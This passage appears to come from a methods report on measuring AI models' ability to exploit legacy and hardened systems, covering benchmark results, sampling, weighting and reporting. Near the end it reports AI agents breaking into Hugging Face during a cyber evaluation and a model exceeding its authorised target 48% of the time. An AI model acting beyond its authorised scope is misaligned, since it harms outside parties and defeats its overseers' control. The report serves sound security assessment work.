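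Rerunning only the solved tasks with protections on saves money but probably undercounts successes. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time with protections off and a quarter of the time with them on. Attempting every task once with protections on would give about 25 successes. Rerunning only the 50 or so tasks that the model happened to solve the first time would give about 12.5 on average. Wang and colleagues gave each model a single attempt per task, so their results may contain this error.

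The time limit also lowers some of the scores. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 solved tasks after 30 minutes.

Mythos Preview obtained the secret value in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one in the task. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks, 90 of them through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases, which is right for testing whether a particular flaw is exploitable. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the higher counts are better for estimating exposure. The difference could be larger on an unsupported device with dozens of known flaws.

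All of these results come from models tested without their usual safeguards. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

ExploitGym has no switch for non-executable memory in ordinary programs, so its "off" setting probably leaves that protection on, as is usual on modern systems. If so, the builds resemble recent router firmware, which usually has a non-executable stack but few canaries. Unlike typical attacks on that firmware, though, the tasks come with source code.

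### Later scores

Newer models have done better on ExploitGym. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 42.4% for that model and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, it lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, Fable 5 at 28.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. The Fable scores come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

These percentages are not comparable with the 17.5% that Mythos Preview's 157 successes represent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised test with 869 tasks, no internet connection, and a cap on tokens instead of time. OpenAI doesn't state whether the protections were on. If they were off, and if Astra would lose successes at the same rate as Mythos Preview, its score with them on would be about 12%, but the table above shows that the second assumption is unreliable.

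OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, up from 25.95% for its preview version, according to CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site. It outscored the newer general model GPT-5.6 Sol, so either specialisation helps a great deal or the settings differed. An assessor using a later score should ask the developer for the protection setting, the limits and the test version.

### Hardened browsers and real systems

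Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that switching off deployed defences changes the ability a test measures. Their test uses 41 known flaws in V8, in normal release builds with every protection on. The model receives the source code and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. It can earn credit for 16 steps, from running the flawed line of code to full code execution. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limit turns because limiting time or cost would favour models with faster servers or lower prices.

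In May 2026, most of the eight public models tested could reach the flawed code and trigger some crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 achieved code execution, on one flaw and only with its maker's command-line tool. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Less than four months later, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5, so the test can no longer show whether a future model is better than Astra. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had listed both ExploitBench and ExploitGym among new tests that models had not yet saturated.

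Astra's 100% may also be partly due to memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI gave it, then recalled another published V8 flaw and used that instead. In response, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0%, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. Recall may not explain the whole drop, because the new test requires exploits against official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable.

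Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses targets closer to the systems people use, including physical phones and routers, databases and file-processing services. Irregular plants no flaws in them and gives the model only a goal, such as reading a protected file. Some targets run the latest version, so the model has to find a zero-day, while others run an old version with a known flaw. Irregular labels which targets have known flaws, and any test of legacy systems should do the same.

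In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Before running the challenges, Irregular sorted them by expected difficulty, using features such as the programming language, the strength of the protections and how closely experts had already examined the code.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
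| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but the results fit the earlier argument that difficulty for a model does not follow a single human scale.

Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It reports results by difficulty, so readers can't work out a success rate for routers or phones. It also warns that scores can be compared only when they come from the same version of the test, run at the same time, because the challenges get easier as flaws become public.

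### Company and industrial networks

Industrial controllers often lack a login or run old firmware, which might make industrial sites easier for models to attack than company networks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks of both kinds, known as cyber ranges. The corporate attack has 32 steps and the industrial one has seven.

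On the corporate range, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best run completed 22 steps, work that would take a human expert about six hours. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none completed more than three.

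Mythos Preview at first failed to complete UK AISI's Cooling Tower, the industrial range. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. The news site The Decoder reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network at the start of the simulation and never reached the industrial equipment.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that the model later completed Cooling Tower in about three of ten attempts and the corporate range in six of ten. This second-hand account covers an AISI update from 13 May 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so current models may well do better.

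The results don't support the idea that industrial sites are easier from start to finish. They also don't show whether the controllers themselves are easier. A model that completes three runs in ten might get through the office network 30% of the time and then always succeed against the equipment, or get through 60% of the time and then succeed half the time. A tester can distinguish these cases by starting some runs inside the industrial network. The success rate in those runs would also be the right one to use for controllers that attackers can reach directly from the internet.

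### What the existing tests leave out

The table sets these tests against the six classes of system from the section on counting legacy systems.

| Class | Existing targets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Desktops and servers | Linux programs and kernel, V8, databases, simulated company networks | Exploit writing on Windows and for closed-source business software |
| Phones | Physical phones in FrontierCyber | Phones that no longer receive updates, as a separate result |
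| Network edge devices | Network devices may be among FrontierCyber's targets | A result for unsupported firewalls and VPN gateways |
| Home routers and cameras | Physical routers in FrontierCyber | A separate result, and cameras |
| Industrial controllers | Cooling Tower | Exploits for the firmware of real controllers |
| Medical devices | None in these tests | The whole class |

ExploitGym has no Windows, iOS or Android targets, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The kernel flaws taken from syzbot, Google's automatic kernel tester, are for x86 processors, whereas many routers use MIPS or Arm chips. The company Irregular plans to add embedded systems, and other groups may already have tests for particular routers or controllers. An assessor should look for existing tests before building new ones.

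One result suggests that closed source is becoming less of an obstacle. In SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used to test Astra, a model gets a compiled program without its source code and has to work out how the program functions. The 262 files include firmware. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test covers only one step of attacking a closed device, and the model does not have to write an exploit. All 262 files also derive from only 19 programs.

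### Dividing systems into strata

To fill the gaps, the assessor first divides the systems into strata. Within a stratum, a model should have roughly the same chance of success on every system. This chance depends most on patch status, protections, hardware type and the attacker's point of entry.

Dividing along every feature soon becomes unaffordable. Six classes, three kinds of patch status (patched, overdue and out of support) and two levels of protection already make 36 strata. With 30 targets in each, the test would need 1,080, more than ExploitGym has. The assessor can merge two strata if the same targets would represent both, or if no data exist to weight them separately. A small suite might look like this:

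| Stratum | Flaws | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Current browsers and servers | Zero-days and flaws disclosed in the past three months | Latest release or the one before the patch, all protections on |
| Servers with overdue patches | Known flaws from the past year | Version before the patch, all protections on |
| Unsupported firewalls and VPN gateways | Flaws disclosed since support ended | Last firmware, on a physical or emulated device |
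| Recent home routers with few protections | Flaws in programs that accept network input | Recompiled programs, with some checks on real routers |
| Old home routers and cameras | Any known flaw | Physical devices |
| Controllers without a login | None needed | Simulated plant with a real or emulated controller |

The assessor should then draw flaws at random from a list for each stratum, because testers who pick flaws themselves will tend to choose famous ones, which have detailed write-ups and often published exploits. If the list is a catalogue of exploited flaws, the success rate will be too high for the stratum as a whole, because the catalogue leaves out flaws that nobody has managed to exploit.

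A stratum without a usable target should stay in the results as "untested", because dropping it would imply that its systems behave like the average of the others.

### How many targets each stratum needs

The minimum number of targets depends on how much uncertainty the assessor can accept when the model fails every time. If a model fails on all n randomly chosen targets, the upper limit on its success rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

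| Targets, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that would exploit a quarter of a stratum could still fail on all ten targets sampled from it. Thirty targets are a reasonable minimum for an important stratum, but the estimate is still imprecise when the model sometimes succeeds. If the true success rate is 40%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with thirty targets and about 10 with a hundred.

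These calculations assume that the targets are independent, but firmware targets often aren't. Thirty flaws might come from six vendors, five from each, and vendors reuse binaries across products. If m is the number of targets per vendor and r is the correlation between results for the same vendor, the effective number of targets is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r). With r = 0.5, the 30 targets count as 30 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent targets. Six more vendors would add more information than 30 more flaws from the original six. SRE-Bench has the same problem because it averages about 14 files per program.

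Repeated attempts on the same target do not add to n, but they show how much luck matters. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. ExploitBench scores the best of several attempts, so Astra's 100% does not mean that it succeeds every time. Best-of-five scoring is fair for a router that restarts after a crash, but the single-attempt success rate is more realistic for a controller that stays down until an engineer arrives.

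Once every stratum has its minimum, the division of the remaining targets has a fairly small effect on the precision of the average. In the invented example from earlier, 70% of systems are hardened (5% success) and 30% have no mitigations (40% success). If a tester divides 200 targets in proportion, 140 to 60, the standard error of the average is 2.3 percentage points. The best possible division, about 102 to 98, reduces it to 2.1. Testing an equal number in each stratum is nearly as precise here and much easier to explain.

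Six strata of 30 targets, with five attempts at each target, make 900 runs. At $34.55, GPT-5.5's average cost per ExploitGym task, the computing would cost about $31,000. Buying devices, restoring them between runs and checking results by hand would probably cost more.

### Testing the same flaw with and without protections

Comparing a protected browser with an unprotected router mixes up the effects of protections, hardware and code quality. To isolate the effect of protections, the tester should compile the same flawed program with and without them, and give the model the same information, tools and number of attempts each time. The tester should run every task both ways, including those the model failed without protections. If this is too expensive, the tester can rerun a random sample of those failures with protections on to estimate how many successes skipping them all would miss.

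For most firmware, a tester should build the combinations of protections that occur on devices and report a result for each, rather than test only with all protections on or all off. Five protections allow 32 combinations, but only a few are common. The five cellular routers that Forescout examined, for example, fell into three broad patterns.

The surrounding software should stay fixed too. Lee and Brumley found that a flaw may behave differently when the libraries around it change, so their test uses the version of every dependency from the original date. For a legacy system, this means using the libraries that shipped with the device, because a 2017 program rebuilt with 2026 libraries may be a different target even if it has the right flaw.

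### When a recompiled program is a poor stand-in

A program recompiled on a desktop computer differs from the same program on a device in its processor, its libraries, which the vendor chooses for the device, and what a model can observe while it runs. In the kernel, as Wang and colleagues note, a changed version or configuration option can require a different exploit. The recompiled program is a fair substitute for the device if these differences have little effect on whether exploits succeed, which the tester can check with a few real devices.

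Suppose a model exploits 20 of 40 flaws in recompiled router programs. The tester then buys the matching routers for a random ten of those flaws. The model exploits six of the ten in the recompiled programs but only three on the routers themselves. Its success rate on the routers is half its rate on the programs, which suggests adjusting the overall 50% to about 25%. Ten routers give only a rough correction, but without them the assessor would have no basis for choosing between the two figures.

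An emulator, which imitates a device's processor and perhaps some of its other hardware, is cheaper than a physical device and easier to reset. It suits programs that need little special hardware, such as a router's web server. Physical devices are better for programs that constantly read sensors or use a radio chip. Irregular keeps racks of phones and other devices that it can return to the same state after each run. Its designers also fix the model's starting position, for example on the same network as the device.

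### Ways in that need no memory error

ExploitGym counts only code execution as success and excludes targets where an attacker could achieve it without corrupting memory. This keeps the test focused, but it leaves out missing logins, command injection and similar weaknesses of legacy systems.

For such weaknesses, the tester should define success by the exploit's effect, such as reading a protected file or changing a setting without permission. WebExploitGym, a benchmark presented in *Ulysses* (2026), does this for real, published flaws in web applications. Each flaw comes with a running copy of the application and one of eight observable effects that shows whether the exploit worked. Irregular reports a similar case on a phone, where an app had permission to read text messages and Astra got it to change and delete them.

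Controllers without a login need a different kind of task, one that measures whether the model can work out which command has a particular physical effect.

Devices that still use factory passwords hardly need a test, because a list of those passwords helps an attacker about as much as a model does. The assessor can record these devices as exposed with or without AI and assign them no uplift.

### Faults in the test and how to notice them

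A model may have seen an exploit during training. The usual sign is a much higher score on old flaws than on those disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model may also name a flaw in the run's transcript that nobody mentioned to it. Dates need checking even when a benchmark is described as new. *Ulysses* states in one place that all its flaws became public after the models were trained, and in another that the models were trained after the flaws became public.

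Recall of known exploits is a serious problem when estimating a model's capability ceiling, because it makes the model look better at solving new problems than it is. It matters less when estimating exposure, because a model that remembers how to exploit a ten-year-old router still puts the router's owner at risk. The tester should therefore keep old flaws in the legacy strata, note which have a public exploit, and report flaws with and without one separately. When measuring uplift, the tester should also give the public exploits to the comparison group working without the model.

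An emulator can make a flaw impossible to exploit, or much easier to exploit than on the real device. If every attempt in a stratum fails, the tester should suspect the emulator. Before the model starts, the tester should confirm that a known exploit, or at least an input that triggers the flaw, has the same effect on the emulator as on a real device. Running the model's finished exploit against a patched copy checks for false successes, since an exploit that still works there must depend on something other than the chosen flaw.

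Some flaws can't lead to code execution. Wang and colleagues have no known working exploit for many of their 898 tasks, and all their runs combined, including the six-hour ones, solved at most 239. Nobody knows how many of the rest are impossible, but if 300 were, Mythos Preview's 157 successes, which are 17.5% of all the flaws, would be 26% of the exploitable ones.

The right percentage depends on the question. To measure exposure, flaws that are impossible to exploit should stay in the sample, provided that the tester drew them at random, because attackers also find such flaws on real systems. To measure the ceiling, the tester should use flaws with a confirmed exploit, such as those from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for working kernel exploits. A flaw can also be exploitable in the other build but not in the protected one, and the paired tests are meant to measure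 that difference.

The most dangerous fault in a test is that it can reach live systems. In an August 2026 investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later tested models on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

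Network logs are the most direct way to detect this fault. A run should stop if there is any connection to an address outside the test, or if the model submits a correct secret value with no matching activity on the target. The revised ExploitGym keeps models offline during a run and prevents them from downloading software, although a real attacker would have internet access.

Physical legacy devices carry an extra risk because many cameras and routers contact their maker's servers as soon as they start. A model that takes over one of these devices could use the connection to reach the maker's live systems. The tester should connect the device only to a simulated copy of the server.

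## Calculating a weighted result

Once testing is over, the assessor has a success rate for each stratum and has to combine them. The score is an average in which each stratum counts according to its weight:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ

Here p is the model's success rate in a stratum, w is the stratum's weight, and k is the number of strata. The weights add up to 1. To find a weight, the assessor multiplies the number of systems in the stratum by their reach and divides by the total for all strata:

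w = (count × reach) ÷ (sum of count × reach over all strata)

An assessor who also wants to account for harm multiplies by consequence in both the numerator and the denominator. Targets within a stratum normally count equally, because assessors rarely have the data to weight them separately.

### What each factor does to the meaning

The earlier invented example had 1,000,000 unsupported home cameras, of which attackers could reach 5%, and 2,000 water-plant controllers, of which they could reach 8%. Suppose a model succeeds against 50% of the cameras and 10% of the controllers, and the assessor judges one successful attack on a controller as bad as 1,000 on cameras.

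| Weight proportional to | Cameras | Controllers | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 99.8% | 0.2% | 49.9% | Share of all these devices the model could exploit if an attacker could reach every one |
| Count × reach | 99.7% | 0.3% | 49.9% | Share of the reachable devices the model could exploit |
| Count × reach × consequence | 23.8% | 76.2% | 19.5% | Share of the possible harm from reachable devices that the model could cause |

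Reach hardly changes the score here because it is similar for both classes. If home routers shielded all but 0.1% of the cameras, there would be 1,000 reachable cameras and 160 reachable controllers, and the score weighted by count and reach would fall to 44.5%.

Because the weights always add up to 1, the score doesn't show how many systems are at risk. If owners in every stratum moved half of their reachable devices behind firewalls, the number of exposed devices would halve but the score would stay the same. An assessor should also publish the figures before they are divided by the total number of reachable devices, which in this example are 50,000 × 50% = 25,000 cameras and 160 × 10% = 16 controllers.

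The success rate and the count also need matching units. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Price index theory* (2022) has a similar rule for averaging price changes. Statisticians must weight the ratios of new prices to old ones by shares of spending, but they must weight the prices themselves by quantities.

Exploit benchmarks usually measure the share of flaws that a model can exploit, while scans and sales figures count devices, and one device can have many flaws. If a device has d flaws within the attacker's reach and the model has the same independent chance p of exploiting each, its chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^d. With ten flaws, a 4.8% success rate per flaw becomes 39% per device, and 20.6% becomes 90%. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that fails on one flaw in an unfamiliar program is likely to fail on the next one too. Still, multiplying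 the success rate per flaw by the number of devices could give a result that is wrong by a large factor.

### A worked example with published figures

This example combines Mythos Preview's results on the ordinary programs in ExploitGym with the adoption rates that Yu and colleagues measured in embedded Linux firmware and, for comparison, in desktop Debian. The model exploited 107 of the 520 flaws (20.6%) with canaries and address randomisation off, and 25 (4.8%) with both on.

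The weighted result uses two strata, binaries with both canaries and position-independent code and binaries missing at least one of them. The weights depend on the share of binaries with both, which Yu and colleagues do not publish. The separate rates for each protection still limit that share, which cannot exceed the lower of the two rates and must be at least their sum minus 100%.

In embedded firmware, 29.7% of binaries have canaries and 11.6% of executables are position-independent, so between 0 and 11.6% have both. For Debian, the rates are 85.3% and 94.0%, so the share with both is between 79.3% (85.3 + 94.0 − 100) and 85.3%. At Debian's lower limit, the weighted score is 0.793 × 4.8% + 0.207 × 20.6% = 8.1%.

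| Mix of binaries | Share with both protections | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded Linux firmware | 0 to 11.6% | 18.7% to 20.6% |
| Debian | 79.3% to 85.3% | 7.1% to 8.1% |

Based on these figures, the share of flaws the model could exploit is 2.3 to 2.9 times as large in the embedded mix as in the Debian mix. Both rows use the same model and the same 520 flaws, so the whole difference comes from the weights.

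The calculation is only an illustration. It counts a binary with one of the two protections as if it had none, which makes the scores too high. The opposite assumption, that either protection alone works as well as both together, gives the lower end of each range. The embedded score should be between 14.1% and 20.6% and the Debian score between 4.8% and 8.1%, so the ranges are wide but don't overlap.

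The two adoption rates also cover different files, because only the canary rate includes libraries. Among Debian's dynamically linked executables, the main type, 89.9% have canaries. Using that figure raises the share with both protections to between 83.9% and 89.9% and lowers the score to between 6.4% and 7.3%. The same correction does not change the embedded range, because position-independent code is the less common protection there.

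The 4.8% figure is probably too low because Wang and colleagues reran only the solved tasks. If a full rerun had found 50 successes instead of 25, the Debian score would be 11.2% to 11.9%, about 50% higher. The embedded score would barely change because so few embedded binaries are in the protected stratum.

Other gaps are harder to put into numbers. ExploitGym's programs are not firmware, and an attacker on a real device usually has less information than the model received. About a quarter of embedded executables lack a non-executable stack, which the unprotected test programs probably have, so some firmware may be easier to exploit than those programs. The adoption rates describe binaries rather than devices, and the weights don't account for whether attackers can reach a system or how much harm an exploit would cause. The 18.7% is therefore an estimate for a mix of files and can't be quoted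 as the share of routers at risk.

### How weights change comparisons between models

GPT-5.4 exploited 38 of the same 520 flaws without protections and two with them. Under the weights above, its scores compare with Mythos Preview's as follows.

| Weights | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programs protected | 20.6% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| Embedded mix | 18.7% to 20.6% | 6.5% to 7.3% | 2.8 to 2.9 |
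| Debian mix | 7.1% to 8.1% | 1.4% to 1.8% | 4.4 to 5.1 |
| All programs protected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12.5 |

Mythos Preview leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. As the share of protected programs grows, the ratio between the models' results rises from 2.8 to 12.5, while the gap shrinks from 13.3 percentage points to 4.4. The ratio is more useful for judging which model is more skilled, and the gap for judging how many more systems the stronger model endangers. The 12.5 ratio is also sensitive to small changes, and would be about six if GPT-5.4 had solved four protected tasks instead of two.

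Weights can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 exploited fewer ordinary programs than Mythos Preview (71 against 107) but more of the 193 Linux kernel flaws (22 against 12). In a score that combines only these two strata, GPT-5.5 moves ahead once the kernel's weight exceeds 57% with protections off, or 53% with protections on. A company that rents out shared servers might reasonably choose such a weight, because its customers already run programs on the machines and a kernel exploit would let them gain further access. The home router example would not justify such a high kernel weight. With one attempt per task and so few successes, chance may explain part of GPT-5.5's lead in the kernel.

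Adding up the successes implicitly weights each type of system by its number of tests. ExploitGym's total of 157 for Mythos Preview gives ordinary programs a weight of 520 ÷ 898 = 58%, V8 21% and the kernel 21%, because Wang and colleagues found usable flaws in those proportions. With equal weights, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 without protections would shrink from 4.1 percentage points to 2.6.

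### What unequal weights cost in precision

Suppose an assessor tests 80 hardened targets and 20 legacy targets and gives legacy systems 60% of the weight. Each hardened target accounts for 40% ÷ 80 = 0.5% of the score, and each legacy target for 60% ÷ 20 = 3%. One lucky success on a legacy target raises the score by three percentage points, so the result is less reliable than a score from 100 equally weighted targets.

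The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a way to measure the loss, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the targets' weights)² ÷ (sum of their squared weights)

The effective sample size in this example is 1 ÷ (80 × 0.005² + 20 × 0.03²) = 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, so the 100 targets provide as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) describes this quantity as the sample size divided by the design effect. The design effect is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Here it is 100 ÷ 50 = 2.

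Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally in every stratum, but they usually don't, because success rates differ. Results vary most when a model succeeds about half the time and least when it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. If the model exploits 5% of the hardened targets and 40% of the legacy ones, most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 legacy targets. The standard error of the score is then 6.6 percentage points, and the 100 targets give the same precision as a simple random sample of about 44. If the model instead exploited 95% of the legacy targets, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the 100 targets would match a simple random sample of about 255.

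Zipf and Valliant estimated total spending from a sample of 50 mental-health organisations, in which larger organisations were more likely to be selected. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.3, which would make the sample only as precise as a simple random sample of about eight. A formula that accounts for the link between size and spending gave 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 70. Kish pointed out in 1992 that his measure applies only in special circumstances, according to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*. An assessor can use Kish's formula as a quick check while planning a test, but should calculate the standard error from the actual success rates afterwards.

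A low effective sample size is also a poor reason to drop the weights. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, note that Kish's formula measures the variance that weights add but not the bias they remove. Their paper is about survey nonresponse, but the same holds here. With success rates of 5% and 40%, the correct weighted score is 26%. A plain average over the 100 targets would be about 12%, with a standard error of only 2.9 points, even though it would be about 14 points too low.

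Related targets reduce the precision further. If the 20 legacy targets came from four vendors, five from each, and results for the same vendor had a correlation of 0.5, the variance in that stratum would triple, according to the earlier formula for related targets. The standard error of the score would rise from 6.6 points to 11.4.

The easiest remedy is to estimate the weights before choosing how many targets to test in each stratum. With 50 targets in each stratum, Kish's effective sample size is 96 and the standard error is 4.3 points, close to the 3.8 points from the best possible division of targets.

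### Fixed weights and current weights

A weighted score can change because the model changed or because the deployed systems did. Suppose that in 2026, 60% of reachable systems are unprotected, and a model exploits 40% of those and 5% of the protected ones. By 2028, owners have replaced enough devices to cut the unprotected share to 40%, and a newer model exploits 50% of the unprotected systems and 10% of the protected ones.

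| | 2026 model | 2028 model |
|---|---|---|
| With 2026 weights | 26% | 34% |
| With 2028 weights | 19% | 26% |

An assessor who used each year's own weights would publish 26% both times, although the newer model is better in both strata, because the improvement in deployed systems exactly offsets the improvement in the model. Each row of the table shows the effect of changing the model while the systems stay the same, and each column shows the effect of changing the systems while the model stays the same.

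Price statisticians have the same problem, because household spending rises when prices rise and also when people buy more. The Australian Bureau of Statistics describes two standard solutions. A Laspeyres index uses the earlier period's quantities for both periods, and a Paasche index uses the later period's. For the results in the table, the Laspeyres method shows the 2028 model as 31% more successful (34 ÷ 26), and the Paasche method shows it as 37% more successful (26 ÷ 19). A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two, which here gives 34%.

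Fixed weights are better for tracking models, because any change in the score then comes from the models or the test. The assessor needs the latest weights to estimate current exposure. Publishing both scores takes almost no extra work, because they use the same success rates.

Fixed weights go out of date. The International Monetary Fund's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* recommends updating the weights in a consumer price index at least every five years and notes that many statistical offices are moving towards annual or biannual updates. These weights also lag behind the prices, because household spending surveys typically produce usable results a year or more after they end. Adoption data lag even more. The worked example above combines exploit tests from 2026 with firmware from 1998 to 2021, so a report needs to state both dates. A yearly update would suit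 most strata, but only if somebody has collected new data, because changing the date on old weights would be misleading.

A revised test, such as the later version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used, creates another break in the series. When price statisticians add a new supplier to an index, they also collect its price for the period before it joins, so that they don't mistake the change of supplier for a change in price. Similarly, a tester can link two versions of a test by running at least one older model on both. Suppose model A scores 20% and model B 30% on the old version, and B scores 24% and model C 36% on the new one. B's score is 1.5 times A's on the old version, and C's is 1.5 times B's on the new one, so C's linked score is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times A's.

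Linking can introduce errors. In one of the Australian Bureau of Statistics' examples, every price and quantity returns to its starting level after three periods, so a correct index would return to 100. The linked Laspeyres index is 101.6 and the linked Paasche index is 98.2. Linking also fails when scores on the old version are close to the maximum. If B had solved 98% of the old version, a better model's score could be at most about 1.02 times B's, however much more capable that model was.

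### A template for reporting

Readers should have the figures for each stratum so that they can recalculate the score with different weights. In this invented example, the assessor tested 30 targets in each of four strata and could not build any targets for the fifth.

| Stratum | Reachable systems (plausible range) | Date of count | Weight | Successes | Success rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
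| Current servers, all protections on | 400,000 (350,000 to 450,000) | March 2026 | 40% | 3 of 30 | 10% (3% to 26%) |
| Servers with overdue patches | 200,000 (100,000 to 300,000) | March 2026 | 20% | 12 of 30 | 40% (25% to 58%) |
| Unsupported firewalls and VPN gateways | 50,000 (25,000 to 100,000) | March 2026 | 5% | 15 of 30 | 50% (33% to 67%) |
| Home routers with few protections | 300,000 (150,000 to 600,000) | 2025, from sales | 30% | 18 of 30 | 60% (42% to 75%) |
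| Industrial controllers | 50,000 (20,000 to 80,000) | 2024 | 5% | Untested | 0 to 100% |

The four tested strata contribute 4 + 8 + 2.5 + 18 = 32.5 percentage points. The untested controllers could add from 0 to 5 more, so the score lies between 32.5% and 37.5% before any allowance for chance. Leaving the controllers out and rescaling the other weights would give 34.2%, but that single figure would not show the uncertainty from the missing controller results.

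A second table describes how the assessor obtained the score.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Exposure of reachable systems in one country |
| Model and conditions | Exact version, safeguards off, two hours and one attempt per target |
| Information given to the model | Source code for servers, firmware file only for routers |
| Weights | Count × reach, without consequence |
| Date of the tests | September 2026 |
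| Score | 32.5% to 37.5% |
| Margin from sampling targets | About 8 percentage points either way |
| Effective sample size, by Kish's formula | 93 of 120 targets |
| Score with last year's weights | Given for the same model |
| Systems at risk | 325,000 to 375,000 |
| Largest source of doubt | Number of home routers |

The last line of the table comes from the checks described next. The number of systems at risk is calculated by counting each target as one system. If the targets are individual flaws, the assessor has to convert the success rates first.

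### Checking how far the result depends on its inputs

The most useful check is to recalculate with each count at the low and high ends of its plausible range. In the template, halving the number of home routers lowers the contribution of the tested strata from 32.5% to 27.6%, and doubling it raises the contribution to 38.8%. Halving or doubling the number of firewalls keeps the contribution between 32.1% and 33.3%. The assessor should therefore spend any remaining time on a better estimate of the number of routers.

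The IMF gives similar advice about collecting prices in different regions of a country. An office should cover a region whose prices behave differently if including it would noticeably change the national figure, but there is little point in spending scarce resources on sparsely populated regions that would hardly affect it. In an exploit test, whether a group of systems can be left out depends on the score being calculated. The firewalls barely affect an average over devices, but they might dominate an average that also accounted for consequences.

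Changing one count at a time can miss errors that occur together. If the sales data overstate how long home devices last, the router and camera counts will both be too high. The assessor can change such inputs together, or draw every input at random from its range a few thousand times and report the spread of scores.

Adoption rates depend on the unit of measurement, so the unit should be checked. In the data from Yu and colleagues, 29.7% of binaries have canaries, but the average across vendors is 10.7%, and the share of binaries falls to 3.28% when QNAP and Synology are excluded. These choices move the lower end of the embedded score in the worked example only from 18.7% to 18.9% or 20.1%, because few embedded binaries have both protections by any of these measures.

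The assessor should also recalculate the result with each vendor left out in turn, since one vendor's products can account for most of the successes in a stratum. When a report compares models, every check should cover their ranking as well as their scores. If two models swap ranks within the plausible range of weights, the assessor should give the weight at which they swap, as in the kernel example, and not name a winner.

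### Whether a single number hides the judgement about consequence

The strongest reason to distrust a weighted score is that it depends on someone's judgment of how bad each kind of attack is. No scan can establish that one attack on a water plant is as bad as 1,000 attacks on home cameras. Once the assessor has multiplied that figure into the weights, a reader who sees a result of 19.5% may mistake it for a measurement.

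Leaving consequence out doesn't solve this, because a score weighted only by count and reach treats the water plant and the camera as equally important. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on the controllers from 10% to 90% and does no better on the cameras. The score weighted by count and reach rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, which most readers would ignore. If the weighting also includes the 1,000-to-1 judgement about consequence, the score rises by 61 points.

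It is better to publish the score without weighting for consequence, then state what weight would change the conclusion. Suppose model A exploits 50% of the cameras and 10% of the controllers, while model B exploits 40% and 30%. Among the reachable devices, A endangers 25,000 cameras and 16 controllers, and B endangers 20,000 and 48. B endangers 32 more controllers but 5,000 fewer cameras, so it does more harm if one controller matters more than about 156 cameras. A water regulator can judge whether that is true without accepting the assessor's own weight, and anyone who thinks a controller matters roughly 1,000 times as much as a camera can see that using 500 or 2,000 instead would not change the ranking.

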